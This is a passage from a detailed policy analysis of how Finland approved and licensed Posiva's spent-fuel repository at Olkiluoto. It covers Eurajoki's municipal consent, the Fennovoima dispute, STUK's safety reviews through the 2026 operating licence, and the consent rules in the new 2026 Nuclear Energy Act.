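The Government did not ask the council for a new statement before the enlargement of 2002. It found that the favourable statement of January 2000 also covered the fuel from TVO's proposed reactor. This was defensible, because the application before the council had expressly allowed for two new reactors. Posiva had not made a new application either. The Government had postponed part of the old one, so a single statement could support two decisions more than a year apart.

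The council would probably have agreed if the Government had asked, since its Olkiluoto Vision had endorsed both a new reactor and a repository. But in January 2000 TVO had not yet applied for the reactor, and the council could not know whether the plant would go to Olkiluoto or Loviisa. By 2002 the councillors would also have had STUK's warning about the timetable. A second vote would have taken little effort and shown whether the original majority still held.

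The council's support for 9,000 tonnes was not a permanent allowance, however. Posiva's letter had also limited the whole application to five reactors, according to the Finnish text of the Government's decision (Valtioneuvosto, 2000). Posiva therefore had to apply again when it wanted more space, in April 2008 for Olkiluoto 4 and in March 2009 for a third reactor at Loviisa. Each new decision in principle needs the host municipality's support, so Eurajoki must have supported the enlargement that the Government approved in 2010.

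The Government decided all the pending applications together in May 2010. It approved one reactor for TVO and one for a new company, Fennovoima, but rejected Fortum's plan for Loviisa, so Posiva's second enlargement had no reactor to serve. Parliament debated the two reactors and the enlargement for Olkiluoto 4 in the same week and voted on them on 1 July. The left-wing newspaper Kansan Uutiset reported that the Left Alliance and the Greens were the strongest opponents. In a later debate, the former minister Mauri Pekkarinen recalled that a clear majority had supported Fennovoima's reactor (Eduskunta 2014).

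After these changes, the 2026 licence allows the amount that Posiva requested in its letter of November 2000. It excludes the 2010 enlargement because that was for fuel from a reactor that was never built.

### Fennovoima's fuel

Fennovoima, which industrial companies and the German energy group E.ON founded in 2007, planned a nuclear plant in northern Finland and expected to send its spent fuel to Olkiluoto, but had not first asked Posiva. Posiva refused to negotiate, and the dispute lasted for years. Kojo and Oksa reconstruct the dispute from public documents and press reports up to 2013.

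Fennovoima argued that Finland had chosen one site for the whole country's waste, and that in decisions over 25 years the Government and Parliament had treated a single repository for all Finnish fuel as being in the overall interest of society. Posiva answered that it was a private company that served its owners, TVO and Fortum, and that nobody could nationalise it. Both were partly right. The Government had approved the project as a solution to a national problem, but its decision covered only fuel from the owners' reactors.

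Posiva also said in 2007 that the rock had no room, citing a maximum of 9,000 tonnes from its environmental impact assessment. A year later it was assessing an enlargement to 12,000 tonnes for its owners' planned reactors. Fennovoima demanded that it study at least 18,000, but the ministry found no grounds to require this. The physical limit was evidently less fixed than Posiva had suggested, although STUK's experts had doubted in 1999 whether fuel from additional reactors would fit.

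Fennovoima then used 24 hectares it had acquired near the repository at Olkiluoto as leverage. It first offered to hand the land over for the disposal of Finnish fuel. In March 2010 it told the ministry that if Posiva kept refusing, Fennovoima might build its own repository there, and that Posiva would not get the land for free.

The State's one means of compulsion was section 29 of the Act, which lets the ministry order companies responsible for nuclear waste to manage it jointly if this would improve safety, save substantial costs or serve some other weighty purpose. But a company becomes responsible only once it has a licence for operations that produce waste, and Fennovoima had no such licence. The ministry was also reluctant to use the power. In 2012 the Ministry of Justice advised that the law would allow fairly drastic obligations to cooperate if the conditions were met.

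Parliament tended to favour Fennovoima. When it ratified the company's reactor in 2010, it resolved that the Government should press the parties to negotiate a joint national solution. The Government had given Fennovoima until 30 June 2016 either to reach an agreement with TVO and Fortum or to begin an environmental assessment for its own repository. In its 2011 programme, the next Government dropped the word "joint" and promised only a national solution, which the responsible minister said did not have to mean Posiva's site. In January 2013, a working party of the ministry and the companies recommended that the companies continue to negotiate on commercial terms.

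Eurajoki had no seat on that working party. In 2008 the chair of its municipal board, Matti Valtonen, had said that the municipality was not enthusiastic about concentrating disposal in its area, wanted to keep its veto over any enlargement, and did not want the State to use coercion. Kojo and Oksa note that this veto applied only to the enlargement, not to the repository that the council had already approved.

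The council's statement of 2000 would have given Eurajoki little protection on its own, because it stipulated that only waste produced in Finland should go into the repository, and Fennovoima's fuel would have met that condition. The Government's more specific permission, which named the reactors and capped the tonnage, kept the fuel out, together with Posiva's refusal. Section 29 might have overcome the refusal, but a larger repository would still have needed a new decision in principle and the council's support. The licence of 2026 covers the amount approved for the owners' five reactors and leaves no allowance for Fennovoima.

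Consent to a broad category such as "Finnish waste" can therefore cover applicants nobody had in mind when the council voted. A municipality that wants to agree only to a particular project has to specify whose waste it will take and how much, and it needs a rule that any change requires its approval.

### Whether each consent made the next one easier

The first consent made the second easier. By 2002 the municipality had already recorded its support, and the design, the site and most of the research were the same. The enlargement meant more tunnels and a longer timetable. The commerce committee referred members to its 2001 report for most of its reasoning.

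The separate decisions gave members of Parliament a real choice. The environment committee supported the repository in 2001 and opposed its enlargement in 2002, as did five members of the commerce committee. If the Government had put everything into one decision, members who opposed a new reactor would have had to accept it or reject the repository for existing waste. Because each enlargement was also tied to a named reactor, Posiva could not keep the space approved for Olkiluoto 4 and use it for someone else's fuel.

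The separation worked less well for the repository itself. In the committees of 2002, members voted for the enlargement if they wanted the reactor and against it if they did not. Hardly anyone considered separately whether Olkiluoto should hold over 60% more fuel than Parliament had approved a year earlier. In 1993 the influence had run the other way, with the unsolved waste problem counting against a reactor.

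Even under a better procedure, a later enlargement would be easier to accept than the original repository. A municipality that has agreed to 4,000 tonnes already has the traffic, the reputation and the permanent presence of the waste, and it keeps all of them if it refuses the next 2,500. This is partly reasonable, because the additional burden is smaller than the first. Still, it means that a council deciding whether to host a repository should consider the largest size the project might reach, as Eurajoki's council did in January 2000.

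## The safety case after consent: the construction licence of 2015 and the operating licence of 2026

When Parliament ratified the first enlargement in 2002, Posiva had approval in principle for the fuel of five reactors, but nobody had yet seen the rock at the depth where the fuel would go. Before it applied to build, Posiva worked for more than a decade on the open questions that STUK had listed in 2000.

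### Underground research and the application of 2012

Finnish regulations require an applicant to study the bedrock at disposal depth before it applies for a construction licence. Posiva began excavating Onkalo in the summer of 2004, in the same rock and to the same depth as the planned repository. Until then, according to Palonen, it had limited means of obtaining new data. Underground, it could examine the rock directly and use the results to improve the design and the predictions of long-term performance.

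Posiva started digging Onkalo, the planned way into the repository, eleven years before it had a licence to build the repository. Because Onkalo would become part of the repository, STUK supervised the excavation with the same procedures it uses for a nuclear facility, as STUK (2015) explains in its statement on the construction licence. This was a sensible precaution, because any damage to the rock would have remained in the finished repository.

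Posiva was a fairly small company that had concentrated on geology and safety assessment. It now had to design a plant for sealing the fuel in canisters and a method for placing them underground, and Palonen admits that it lacked some of the expertise. He adds that in 2001 engineers understood well the safety requirements for handling fuel at the surface, but not those for handling it underground or for the period after closure. The disposal concept, he writes, "had not been tested thoroughly with regards to its long-term performance". His account is franker than the Government's reasons of December 2000, which called the concept safe according to current knowledge.

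Posiva and STUK agreed that Posiva would submit a preliminary application in 2009 and the final one in 2012, so that STUK could point out insufficient data while there was still time to collect more. The arrangement probably saved Posiva from a formal rejection, but it also gave STUK a part in shaping an application that it would later judge. Regulators often work this way. It usually improves the application, but it makes an outright refusal less likely, because the regulator asks for more work on the worst gaps before anyone has to rule on them.

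Posiva filed the final application in December 2012, with a safety case called TURVA. The safety case described how the repository and its surroundings were expected to develop, as well as possible variations and disturbances. Posiva picked the most significant of these cases in which radioactive substances would escape, and calculated the doses to people and the releases to the environment. All the results were below the limits in a government decree of 2008.

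The application covered 9,000 tonnes of uranium, including fuel from the planned Olkiluoto 4 reactor. STUK stated that its conclusions would still hold if TVO did not build that reactor, because less fuel would only need less rock. Palonen, writing after the licence was granted, gives 6,500 tonnes, the amount without Olkiluoto 4.

### What STUK accepted in 2015, and what it postponed

The ministry asked STUK for its statement in February 2013 and received it in February 2015. During those two years, Posiva sent its documents in several batches and updated them, partly because STUK kept asking for clarification. STUK concluded that the facility "can be constructed to be safe", and that radiation exposure after closure would stay below the limits "with high probability". The Government granted the construction licence in November 2015.

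By then STUK could answer some of the questions it had left open in 2000, the most concrete of which was the quality of the canister. It found that manufacturing tests had shown, well enough for the construction licence, that Posiva could make the components. Posiva and the Swedish company SKB had also practised placing a canister, its clay and the tunnel backfill in SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö. STUK reported that studies of the site had revealed nothing unfavourable to long-term safety. It went further than in 2000 and found the rock suitable for the repository Posiva proposed.

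STUK attached its remaining demands to particular steps in the work:

- Before Posiva built structures or manufactured components, STUK had to verify their detailed design.
- Before Posiva excavated the tunnels that would hold the canisters, STUK had to review tests showing that it could install the canisters, clay and backfill accurately enough.
- While building the first of those tunnels, Posiva had to prove that its system for classifying rock was reliable.
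- Before the operating licence, Posiva had to carry out a development programme for the barriers and improve the safety case.

The demand about rock classification was important. In 2000 STUK had thought it unlikely that rock movement after an ice age would break many canisters, provided that Posiva placed the repository well. Posiva therefore needs a dependable way to tell good rock from bad as it digs, and in 2015 it still had to show that it had one.

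In a separate review of the safety case, STUK found the analysis sufficient "for the purposes of the construction licence stage" and generally up to the current international level. It still wanted Posiva to clarify its arguments and reduce the uncertainty about how the barriers would perform. These qualifications were reasonable, because nobody can test a method of building disposal tunnels without building some. But each time STUK accepted evidence as good enough for the current stage, Posiva invested more before the outstanding question came up again.

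### Copper corrosion and the clay around it

A doubt about the copper canister persisted after consent. Copper corrodes easily where there is oxygen, but the oxygen in a sealed repository should soon run out, and chemists generally expect copper to be stable in pure water without it. In 1986 the Swedish researcher Gunnar Hultquist suggested that copper could take oxygen from the water molecules themselves and so keep corroding. Peter Szakálos and colleagues revived the claim in 2007, seven years after Eurajoki's vote. If they were right, the canister's 5-centimetre copper shell might not last the 100,000 years Posiva had planned for.

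Posiva announced in 2015 that research had settled the matter and that copper would not corrode significantly without oxygen. Later evidence mostly supports this claim. OKDiario cites a 2018 paper, recorded at Uppsala University, in which researchers kept copper in pure oxygen-free water for months and found neither hydrogen nor oxidised copper, the two signs of corrosion. The experiment is a good test of whether the reaction happens at a noticeable speed, but it cannot rule out a very slow one. SKB, however, concluded that there was no reason to expect corrosion to exceed what established theory predicts by enough to matter for safety.

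Pure water is also the simplest case. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, who reviewed the Swedish repository for the country's regulator, list other mechanisms that critics raised in a debate that also reached court there. Sulphide in the groundwater can attack the copper in small spots or help crack it under stress, and radiation from the fuel might also have an effect. Whether these mechanisms matter depends on the water at the site and how much of it reaches the metal.

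The clay is important because it slows corrosive substances on their way to the copper. In STUK's 2000 calculations, the clay and rock kept releases within the limits even if the copper failed, as long as they worked as assumed. Early corrosion would therefore remove much of the margin for error but would not necessarily make the repository unsafe.

STUK never made its approval depend on the copper alone. In its summary of the 2015 review, it asked for less uncertainty about the barriers in general. By December 2025 STUK had singled out the clay, because Posiva had replaced the material in its original plans. STUK said the new clay's effect on long-term safety still needed evaluation. Since the clay protects the copper, that evaluation would also have to cover how well the canisters were protected.

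Eurajoki's council probably could not have dealt with any of this. In 2000 STUK had published the warning that early copper failure needed more research, but Szakálos had not yet made his claim and Posiva had not yet chosen the new clay. Chemists and regulators debated the question, and the municipality had no formal part in settling it.

### A review that took four years

Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021 and asked for it to run from March 2024. STUK started its review in May 2022, once it had enough material, and the ministry wanted its opinion by the end of 2023. *World Nuclear News' Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* gives the later deadlines as the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026. STUK missed the last one too and delivered its statement on 4 August 2026. The review took four years and three months, compared with the ministry's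 hoped-for 20 months or so.

Posiva's own changes caused part of the delay. In STUK's January 2025 press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility*, project manager Antti Tynkkynen explained that Posiva had to describe even the smallest change to the disposal systems in detail, and that STUK had to check its effect on long-term safety. STUK also complained of deficiencies and inconsistencies in the material. Some of the delay came from bad forecasting, since STUK still expected in January to finish well before the end of 2025.

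In the same release, STUK reported more worrying signs that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to press ahead before it had fully taken account of its plans or of the requirements of the nuclear sector. STUK had increased its supervision as a result. A company's habit of hurrying is harder to correct than a missing calculation, and it could affect every canister the company seals. It is reassuring that STUK noticed the problem and reported it publicly, but the problem was still there three years after Posiva had applied to operate the facility.

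The ministry's last deadline was the end of June 2026, "if it is possible to do so by then". STUK refused to write its safety assessment until it had examined Posiva's final safety report, operating limits and supporting analyses.

### The statement of August 2026 and the licence of October

STUK announced in *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) ("STUK supports an operating licence for the spent fuel repository") that the facility met the safety requirements of the Act and its decree, so radiation and nuclear safety were no obstacle to a licence. The assessment covered operation, the period after closure and Posiva's organisational readiness. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

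The Government granted the licence on 22 October. Its main terms, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), are:

- **Spent fuel.** Posiva may dispose of at most 6,500 tU from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa plants. STUK's director general, Petteri Tiippana, had said in August that waste from other plants, including future small reactors, would need separate solutions, according to Demokraatti's *Ministeriö* (2026).
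- **Other waste.** Posiva may handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste and dispose of up to half of it. It may also take a limited amount of radioactive waste from hospitals and research institutes in Finland.
- **Duration.** The licence runs to the end of 2070.
- **Safety reviews.** Within ten years Posiva must submit a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case.
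- **Records.** Posiva must store the essential data about the disposal so that the State can have it after closure.

The ten-year term is stricter than the Act, which allows 15 years between reviews of large-scale waste disposal. STUK had asked for the shorter term because, according to Tynkkynen, the first years of operation will show how the plans and methods work in practice.

STUK's request for an updated safety case requires Posiva to bring the case into line with the disposal system it actually takes into use. This suggests that the version STUK approved does not yet match that system in every detail, which would be unsurprising after so many late changes. STUK evidently judged the remaining difference small enough for operation to start. If Posiva placed its maximum of 60 canisters a year from the beginning, about 600 of the planned 3,300 would be underground before the update was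 due. The true number will be lower because Posiva will need time to reach full speed, but several hundred canisters may already be in the rock when the most complete version of the safety case is ready.

Disposal had not begun when the Government granted the licence, because STUK still had to carry out its final inspection. Posiva also has to finish commissioning, including tests that STUK must verify and approve. In August the company was aiming to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*, but in October it gave no detailed schedule. The first reports of the licence mention no appeal, but they appeared within a day or so, too soon to show whether anyone would appeal.

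### The stages compared

Posiva has not disclosed the repository's cost. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, in *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026), puts it at about €1 billion but gives no source. For the earlier stages, the last column below therefore lists what Posiva had done or built.

| Stage | Safety document | Question it answered | Who could stop the project | Already committed |
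|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle, 2000 to 2001 | TILA-99 and STUK's preliminary assessment | Has anything emerged to suggest that a safe repository is impossible here? | Eurajoki's council, the Government, Parliament | Site studies since 1983. The Act barred binding contracts and large excavations. |
| Construction licence, 2015 | The TURVA safety case of 2012 | Do the plans meet the safety requirements? | STUK, the Government | Onkalo, dug from 2004 and meant to become part of the repository |
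| Operating licence, 2026 | The safety case filed in 2021 and later revised | Does the facility as built meet them? | STUK, the Government | The encapsulation plant and the first part of the repository, at an estimated €1 billion |
| Start of disposal, still to come | STUK's inspection under section 20 | Is everything ready for safe operation? | STUK, and the ministry if the waste funding is not in place | As above |
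| Review due by October 2036 | Updated safety case | Is the system in use still safe in the light of experience? | STUK, which may restrict or halt operation | As above, and up to several hundred canisters in the rock |

The safety documents grew more demanding as fewer bodies were able to refuse the project. The council made its last decision on the original repository in 2000 and Parliament in 2001, years before Posiva wrote the safety case for either licence. After that, Parliament voted only on the enlargements of 2002 and 2010, and the council could have blocked only the second. The Government kept its power to refuse, although the consequences of refusing grew more serious.

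### Whether a new finding could have gone back to Eurajoki

Palonen writes that Eurajoki kept a right of veto through both licensing stages, to be used if Posiva's updated safety case failed to meet the requirements, and that Parliament ratified the construction licence. Neither claim fits the Act, which requires the council's support and Parliament's vote only for a decision in principle. The legal conditions that STUK listed for the construction licence in 2015 do not include new consent from the council or Parliament.

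The decision in principle would have lapsed if Posiva had not applied for a construction licence by May 2016, and a new one would have needed the support of Eurajoki's council. A serious safety problem found in Onkalo might therefore have given the council a second vote, if solving it had delayed the application past the deadline. A delay over money would have had the same effect.

If a problem had ruled out Olkiluoto, Posiva would have needed a new site, perhaps its second choice at Loviisa, and the council there would have had the veto.

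The change of clay falls between these cases. It altered one of the three barriers, and STUK spent much of its last year of review on the consequences. But the decision of 2000 had left much of the design open, so a different clay was well within what the Government had approved. A broader approval lets a developer change more without asking again. Requiring a new council vote for each technical change would be unworkable. A narrower rule could have required one only if STUK found that a change, or a new discovery, materially weakened the case for long-term safety. The Act had no such rule, and the council's support continued to count for a design it had never seen.

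### Whether STUK could still refuse

On paper STUK's position was strong, since the Government could not grant either licence without its support. It is less clear whether STUK could in practice have withheld that support in 2026, with the facility built and Finland about to open the first repository of its kind. By the time STUK published its statement, the Government's own power to refuse was close to a formality. That day the climate and environment minister, Sari Multala, told the news agency STT that she expected the Government to grant the licence unanimously, according to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026). She said that all the governing parties strongly supported nuclear power and that she foresaw no problems now that STUK was in favour.

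STUK's record is more encouraging. It delayed the project two years and seven months past the original deadline, although the plant was complete. It also publicly criticised Posiva's work and made the company justify changes it had already chosen. A regulator that had lost its independence would probably have accepted the evidence as sufficient in 2023 and moved the clay question into the licence conditions.

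Delay, however, has less serious consequences than refusal. Spent fuel can stay in the pools for some more years without much added risk, so STUK could keep asking for better evidence. Refusal would have left Finland with a legal duty to dispose of its fuel at home and no approved place to do it. STUK had also been involved since the 1980s, had argued in 2000 against a long delay, and had found the site suitable in 2015. Refusing in 2026 on grounds it could have seen earlier would have meant admitting its own mistake.

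The order of the work reduced the need for such a refusal. A developer can correct a bad clay or a faulty weld, so the regulator should wait until it has, but nobody can correct unsuitable rock. Posiva examined the rock from 2004, before it had built the encapsulation plant and most of the repository, and STUK could have rejected the site in 2015 at a much lower cost than in 2026. By 2026 most of the open questions concerned things Posiva could fix, so a power to delay was nearly as effective as a power to refuse.

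The State was also under less financial pressure to license the repository than one might expect. The Act's right to compensation does not cover a refusal on safety grounds, so Posiva's owners would have borne the loss if STUK had found the repository unsafe.

It is unclear how STUK would have handled a serious, irreparable flaw discovered late, such as new evidence that the rock would move more after an ice age than anyone had calculated. No such flaw emerged, so STUK's conduct since 2021 is good evidence that it will make a developer wait, but only indirect evidence that it would have rejected Olkiluoto. The inspection before the first canister goes down is STUK's last chance to refuse while all the fuel is still at the surface.

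## The 2026 Nuclear Energy Act: a later municipal veto and no vote in Parliament

On 17 June 2026, Parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act by 126 votes to 61, with 12 members absent, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 69/2026 rd* (2026). Posiva received its operating licence four months later, under the law that Parliament had voted to repeal. The new Act keeps the decision in principle and the two licences, but a future host municipality will vote later in the process than Eurajoki did, and Parliament will not vote on individual projects.

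After Parliament approves an act, the President must confirm it before it can enter into force. The text Parliament approved, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), leaves the starting date blank. Under the bill, the act was to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The 61 votes against are a poor measure of opposition to the new procedure. Because of Finland's NATO membership, the Government was also proposing to lift the country's ban on nuclear explosives, and the commerce committee removed the ban from the new Act to be consistent with that proposal. According to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 67/2026 rd* (2026), the Social Democrat Lauri Lyly moved to reject the bill in the debate of 15 June because the ban had been removed, and called the rest of the bill sound. The Left Alliance objected to both the removal of the ban and the loss of Parliament's vote.

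### What the Act means for Posiva

Section 477 leaves existing decisions in principle and licences in force under their existing terms. Posiva needs no new approval, and Eurajoki's council gets no second vote on the repository. The facility and its organisation must comply with the new Act by the end of 2032, and if a licence condition conflicts with the Act, the Act prevails. A company that holds an unused decision in principle from the old system can apply for a construction licence without new municipal support, presumably because a council has already given it.

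Under the 1987 Act, Posiva needed a new decision in principle, and therefore the council's support, when it wanted more space than it had originally applied for. Section 314 of the new Act treats an increase in the amount of waste as a change to the existing licence. The conditions for such a change are the same as for granting a licence, and they do not include municipal support. On a plain reading, the Government could therefore let Posiva take more than 6,500 tU even if the council objected.

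The ministry might instead treat a large extension as a new facility, which would need the council's approval, but the licensing sections do not specify when an extension counts as one. Eurajoki could comment in any case, and it could appeal if the change required an environmental impact assessment. The municipality may have lost the veto over enlargements that it wanted to keep in 2008.

The Act also changes what happens when Posiva's licence expires at the end of 2070, about half a century before the company expects to finish. Section 312 allows the Government to extend an operating licence under conditions concerning safety, the environment, international obligations and the company's record. The overall interest of society is not one of these conditions, although it remains a general principle of the Act. The Government would ask Eurajoki for a statement but would not need its agreement.

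### The new order of decisions

The decision in principle still asks whether a project is in the overall interest of society. Section 297 tells the Government to consider seven matters in particular:

- the need for the project in the country's energy supply;
- its economic, environmental and other effects;
- its feasibility, and how the plan takes the Act's requirements into account;
- the developer's competence and finances;
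- the competence and finances of the future licence holder, which may be a different company;
- the timetable;
- the estimated risks.

The 2026 Act no longer lists the site, to which the 1987 Act gave particular attention, among the factors to weigh. It also drops the separate rule that the Government may not approve a project if facts have emerged indicating that a safe facility is impossible. Feasibility and risk are now factors to weigh, whereas the 1985 bill deliberately kept safety out of the weighing. The Act makes up for this at the next step by requiring favourable statements from STUK before a company can apply to build.

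| | 1987 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | Judges a named site | Judges the project in general; no site needed |
| Who takes it | The Government | The Government, or the ministry for reactor projects of up to 50 MW of heat in total |
| Parliament | Lets the decision stand or overturns it | Receives a report from the Government |
| Host municipality's support | Needed for the decision in principle | Needed before the company can apply for a construction licence |
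| Project's environmental impact assessment | Part of the application for a decision in principle | Needed before the construction licence application |
| STUK's first findings on the site | In its preliminary safety assessment | In separate statements before the construction licence application |

The ministry must still carry out the broader kind of environmental assessment that Finnish law requires for official plans and programmes before a decision in principle, and the public may comment on the draft. Eduskunta's environment committee states in its opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto YmVL 16/2026 vp* (2026), that this assessment neither replaces nor anticipates the one for the actual project.

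Section 305 of the new Act extends the municipal veto to every nuclear facility, whatever its size, including separate plants for handling or storing waste. The old Act required municipal support only for projects that needed a decision in principle, which left out reactors of 50 MW or less. However, the old Act let a municipality block a uranium mine or mill. Under the new one, STUK licenses plants that extract uranium, and the host municipality may only comment and appeal.

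### What a council will know when it votes

Under section 305, the authority can take up a construction licence application only if it includes a statement from the host municipality in favour of building the facility described in the application. By then the company must also have:

- a finding by STUK that emergency, security and transport arrangements can work at the site;
- STUK's binding confirmation of what the site requires of the design, for example because of natural conditions there;
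- a finding by STUK that a facility based on the company's concept can be expected to meet the safety requirements;
- a completed environmental impact assessment, with the authority's reasoned conclusion.

The company must also show that there have been no changes at the site, and no new information about it, that could substantially affect STUK's statements about the site. This rule is useful for a repository because most unexpected findings are likely to concern the rock.

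The impact assessment is on this list because Parliament changed the bill. The Government's version would have let a company complete the assessment after applying, so a council might have had to answer before seeing the results. Experts told the environment committee that municipalities needed the information in time for their decisions, and the commerce committee accepted the environment committee's amendment.

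The amendment does not fully guarantee an informed vote. Section 305 lists what must be ready when the company applies, but does not set the order in which the company must obtain it. A council could therefore vote, by choice or under pressure from the company, before STUK had reported or the impact assessment was complete. But it can also wait for both, because the application cannot proceed without its support.

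If the new rules had applied to Posiva, Eurajoki's council could have voted as late as December 2012, when the company applied for its construction licence, instead of in January 2000. By 2012 Posiva had been digging Onkalo for eight years and had written the TURVA safety case, so the council would have known much more about the rock and the canisters.

Eurajoki would still not have had STUK's verdict on the safety case, which came in February 2015. It also could not have voted on anything that emerged during the operating licence review, including STUK's concerns about the new clay. The Act moves the veto later, but it still comes before the regulator has examined the full evidence.

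### What the company will have spent

A municipality that votes late is better informed, but it is harder for it to vote freely because more money is at stake. By 2012, Posiva stood to lose Onkalo as well as its site studies if it was refused.

The 1987 Act barred large commitments until Parliament had decided. The new Act's chapter on the decision in principle contains no similar rule. It also has no provision on underground research, although this is a repository's first major expense and happens well before any application to build.

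A late veto suits reactors reasonably well. If one municipality refuses, the company loses its site studies, planning and impact assessment, but it can take its design, and with it much of its work, to another. But most of what a repository developer learns before applying concerns one particular body of rock, and it loses nearly all of that if the council refuses.

The company could reduce its risk by asking the council for an early promise. But section 305 requires support for the facility described in the application, so a general statement of support made ten years earlier might not count. This wording should also make it harder for the Government to reuse an old statement, as it did for the enlargement of 2002.

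The new procedure also reverses the order of consent. Eurajoki agreed before the Government and Parliament did, but in future a council will decide whether to host a project after the Government has declared it to be in the overall interest of society. A council that refuses will be obstructing a national decision, though other municipalities could still agree to host the project if the company is also talking to them.

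### Planning powers and appeals

A municipality keeps its power over land use. The Government cannot grant a construction licence unless a local detailed plan reserves the area for a nuclear facility, and the municipality draws up and approves that plan. Both committees describe this as a planning monopoly that lets a municipality prevent a nuclear facility on its territory. Projects of national or regional importance must also be included in the regional plan.

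This was also true under the 1987 Act, so it does not replace what municipalities have lost at the first stage. But a council does make two separate decisions, one on the plan and one on its statement of support. Section 305 does not require the plan to be finished when the company applies, so a council that had supported the project could perhaps still delay the plan. Like the 1987 Act, the new Act has no procedure for withdrawing support.

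The host municipality also gains an express right to appeal against a construction licence, and against later licences for projects that require an impact assessment. Environmental organisations and people whose interests a licence may affect can appeal too. The licence decision must respond to the specific demands in people's statements and objections, which is more than the old public hearing guaranteed. The decision in principle still cannot be appealed, but this matters less to local residents than it did in 2000 because the decision no longer settles a site.

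An appeal is weaker than a veto. A court can examine whether the Government followed the law, but it is unlikely to overturn a licence just because the municipality does not want the facility. The Government may also let work begin before the courts have finished, if this does not make the appeal pointless and the company provides security for any losses.

### Why the Government wanted the change

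The 1987 Act had been amended about 30 times since it took effect in March 1988. The Eduskunta's commerce committee calls the amended Act complicated and hard to follow in its report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026). The Government's programme also aimed to make Finland an attractive place to build reactors.

Under the old procedure, a company had to choose a site, get the municipality's consent and pay for an impact assessment before it knew whether the Government would accept the project. The new procedure lets it get the Government's decision first, at lower cost, and spend more only if the project is accepted. It can also choose or change its technology afterwards. The committee thought this would let companies spread their risks and build the same approved design several times, at one or more sites.

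Small reactors were the main reason for wanting this flexibility, because a decision in principle tied to one site and one plant would poorly suit a company that wants to build ten identical heating reactors. Five Finnish energy companies have made preliminary plans to use small reactors, partly to heat cities. Finland has none yet, and the environment committee expected wider use only in the 2030s. When the committee gave its opinion in April, only Russia and China had any in operation.

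The environment committee gave a different reason for removing Parliament's vote. It argued that when Parliament lets a decision in principle stand, it is in practice making an administrative decision, which is not its usual job. The company's application also becomes part of what Parliament has approved, which makes it unclear how far a later licence may depart from the application. The committee argued that the line between the political judgement and the legal and technical review is clearer if the Government decides alone. The commerce committee added that Parliament would still set the conditions for nuclear energy through the Act.

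The argument about departures from the application is partly convincing for reactors, but Posiva's case suggests that the old procedure could accommodate such changes. The decision of 2000 left much of the design open, and Posiva later changed the clay without returning to Parliament. The argument that Parliament still sets the conditions is weaker, because a member who supports nuclear energy under strict conditions may still oppose a particular project, and the new Act gives that member no way to stop it.

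The Constitutional Law Committee found that letting the Government make the decision and report it to Parliament was consistent with section 3 of the Constitution, which divides the powers of the State and makes the Government answerable to Parliament. This finding does not show that giving up Parliament's vote was wise. The committee's more serious criticisms concerned surveillance outside nuclear plants and STUK's powers to issue regulations, and the commerce committee proposed changes to address them.

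### The objections

Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance told Parliament that because it represents the whole of society, the Government should not bypass it when judging society's overall interest. She also objected that the decision in principle would no longer require statements from the host municipality and its neighbours, and that the impact assessment would come later. In her view, the reform mainly served the developers' finances.

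The most detailed criticism came from Jenni Pitko of the Greens, who chaired the environment committee and was the only member to dissent from its opinion. Pitko accepted that nuclear energy had a place in the energy mix and welcomed the new rules for small reactors. She was concerned about legitimacy, because a company could obtain a decision in principle without a site, and even if it had one in mind, it would not need the municipality's consent. By the time residents could respond to a full assessment, the project would be far advanced. She wanted the Government, before any decision in principle, to compare the environmental effects of alternative sites and establish whether the intended municipalities agreed.

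The committee majority replied that a developer would still have to study alternative sites in its impact assessment, and could start the assessment early. That is true, but comparing sites once a company has prepared one is unlikely to change its choice. Posiva's assessment, by contrast, covered four candidate sites.

Pitko was less accurate about Parliament. She wrote that no nuclear project had ever failed at Parliament's stage, apparently to show that the vote did not hold projects back. But Parliament rejected a reactor in 1993, partly because of the waste problem, and this gave the power companies a strong motive to solve it. That history is a better argument for keeping the vote than the one she gave.

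Eurajoki and the Association of Finnish Local and Regional Authorities sent the commerce committee written statements, but the committee does not attribute a position to either in its general reasons. It says there that most of the experts it consulted viewed the new licensing system favourably, and that local influence will matter more as reactors move closer to towns. The committee seems to have regarded the approval in section 305, the planning monopoly and the right of appeal as sufficient protection.

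### Whether Finland still regards the 2000 procedure as a model

Lyly approved of the new Act's reliance on the old one for nuclear waste, telling Parliament that Finland led the world in this area. The commerce committee kept the old Act's main principles, including the companies' responsibility for their waste and its costs, and reported that experts thought this continuity helped public acceptance.

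The politicians did not defend the early local vote as one of the reasons for that success. Juha Viitala, a Social Democrat from Rauma, next to Eurajoki, told Parliament that nuclear power was well accepted in his area because people had come to understand it better. He did not mention the veto. Neither committee discussed how the new order would work when choosing a repository site. The order was designed for reactors and also applied to repositories.

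Legislators valued the outcome of the 2000 procedure and the rules on waste, but gave up the order of consent once it became inconvenient for a different kind of project. This suggests that Finland does not regard the procedure as worth preserving. The reform was not a judgement that the procedure had failed, however, and nobody argued that Eurajoki had voted too early or that Parliament should not have ratified the project.

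The Act keeps the ban on bringing foreign waste to Finland for disposal, except in small amounts. Koskela's claim that it would allow disposal of foreign waste was overstated, but the Act does allow foreign waste to be handled and temporarily stored with the Government's permission. The committees expected that Posiva might use its encapsulation plant to package other countries' fuel. A licence to handle and store nuclear waste under section 220 needs the host municipality's approval, so Posiva should need Eurajoki's approval for this.

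The commerce committee supported the ban on disposal "at this stage", mainly because of public acceptance, and thought Parliament should reassess the import and export rules in future. If Parliament lifted the ban, the new Act makes it less clear that Eurajoki's council, which agreed in 2000 only to Finnish waste, could refuse the extra fuel.

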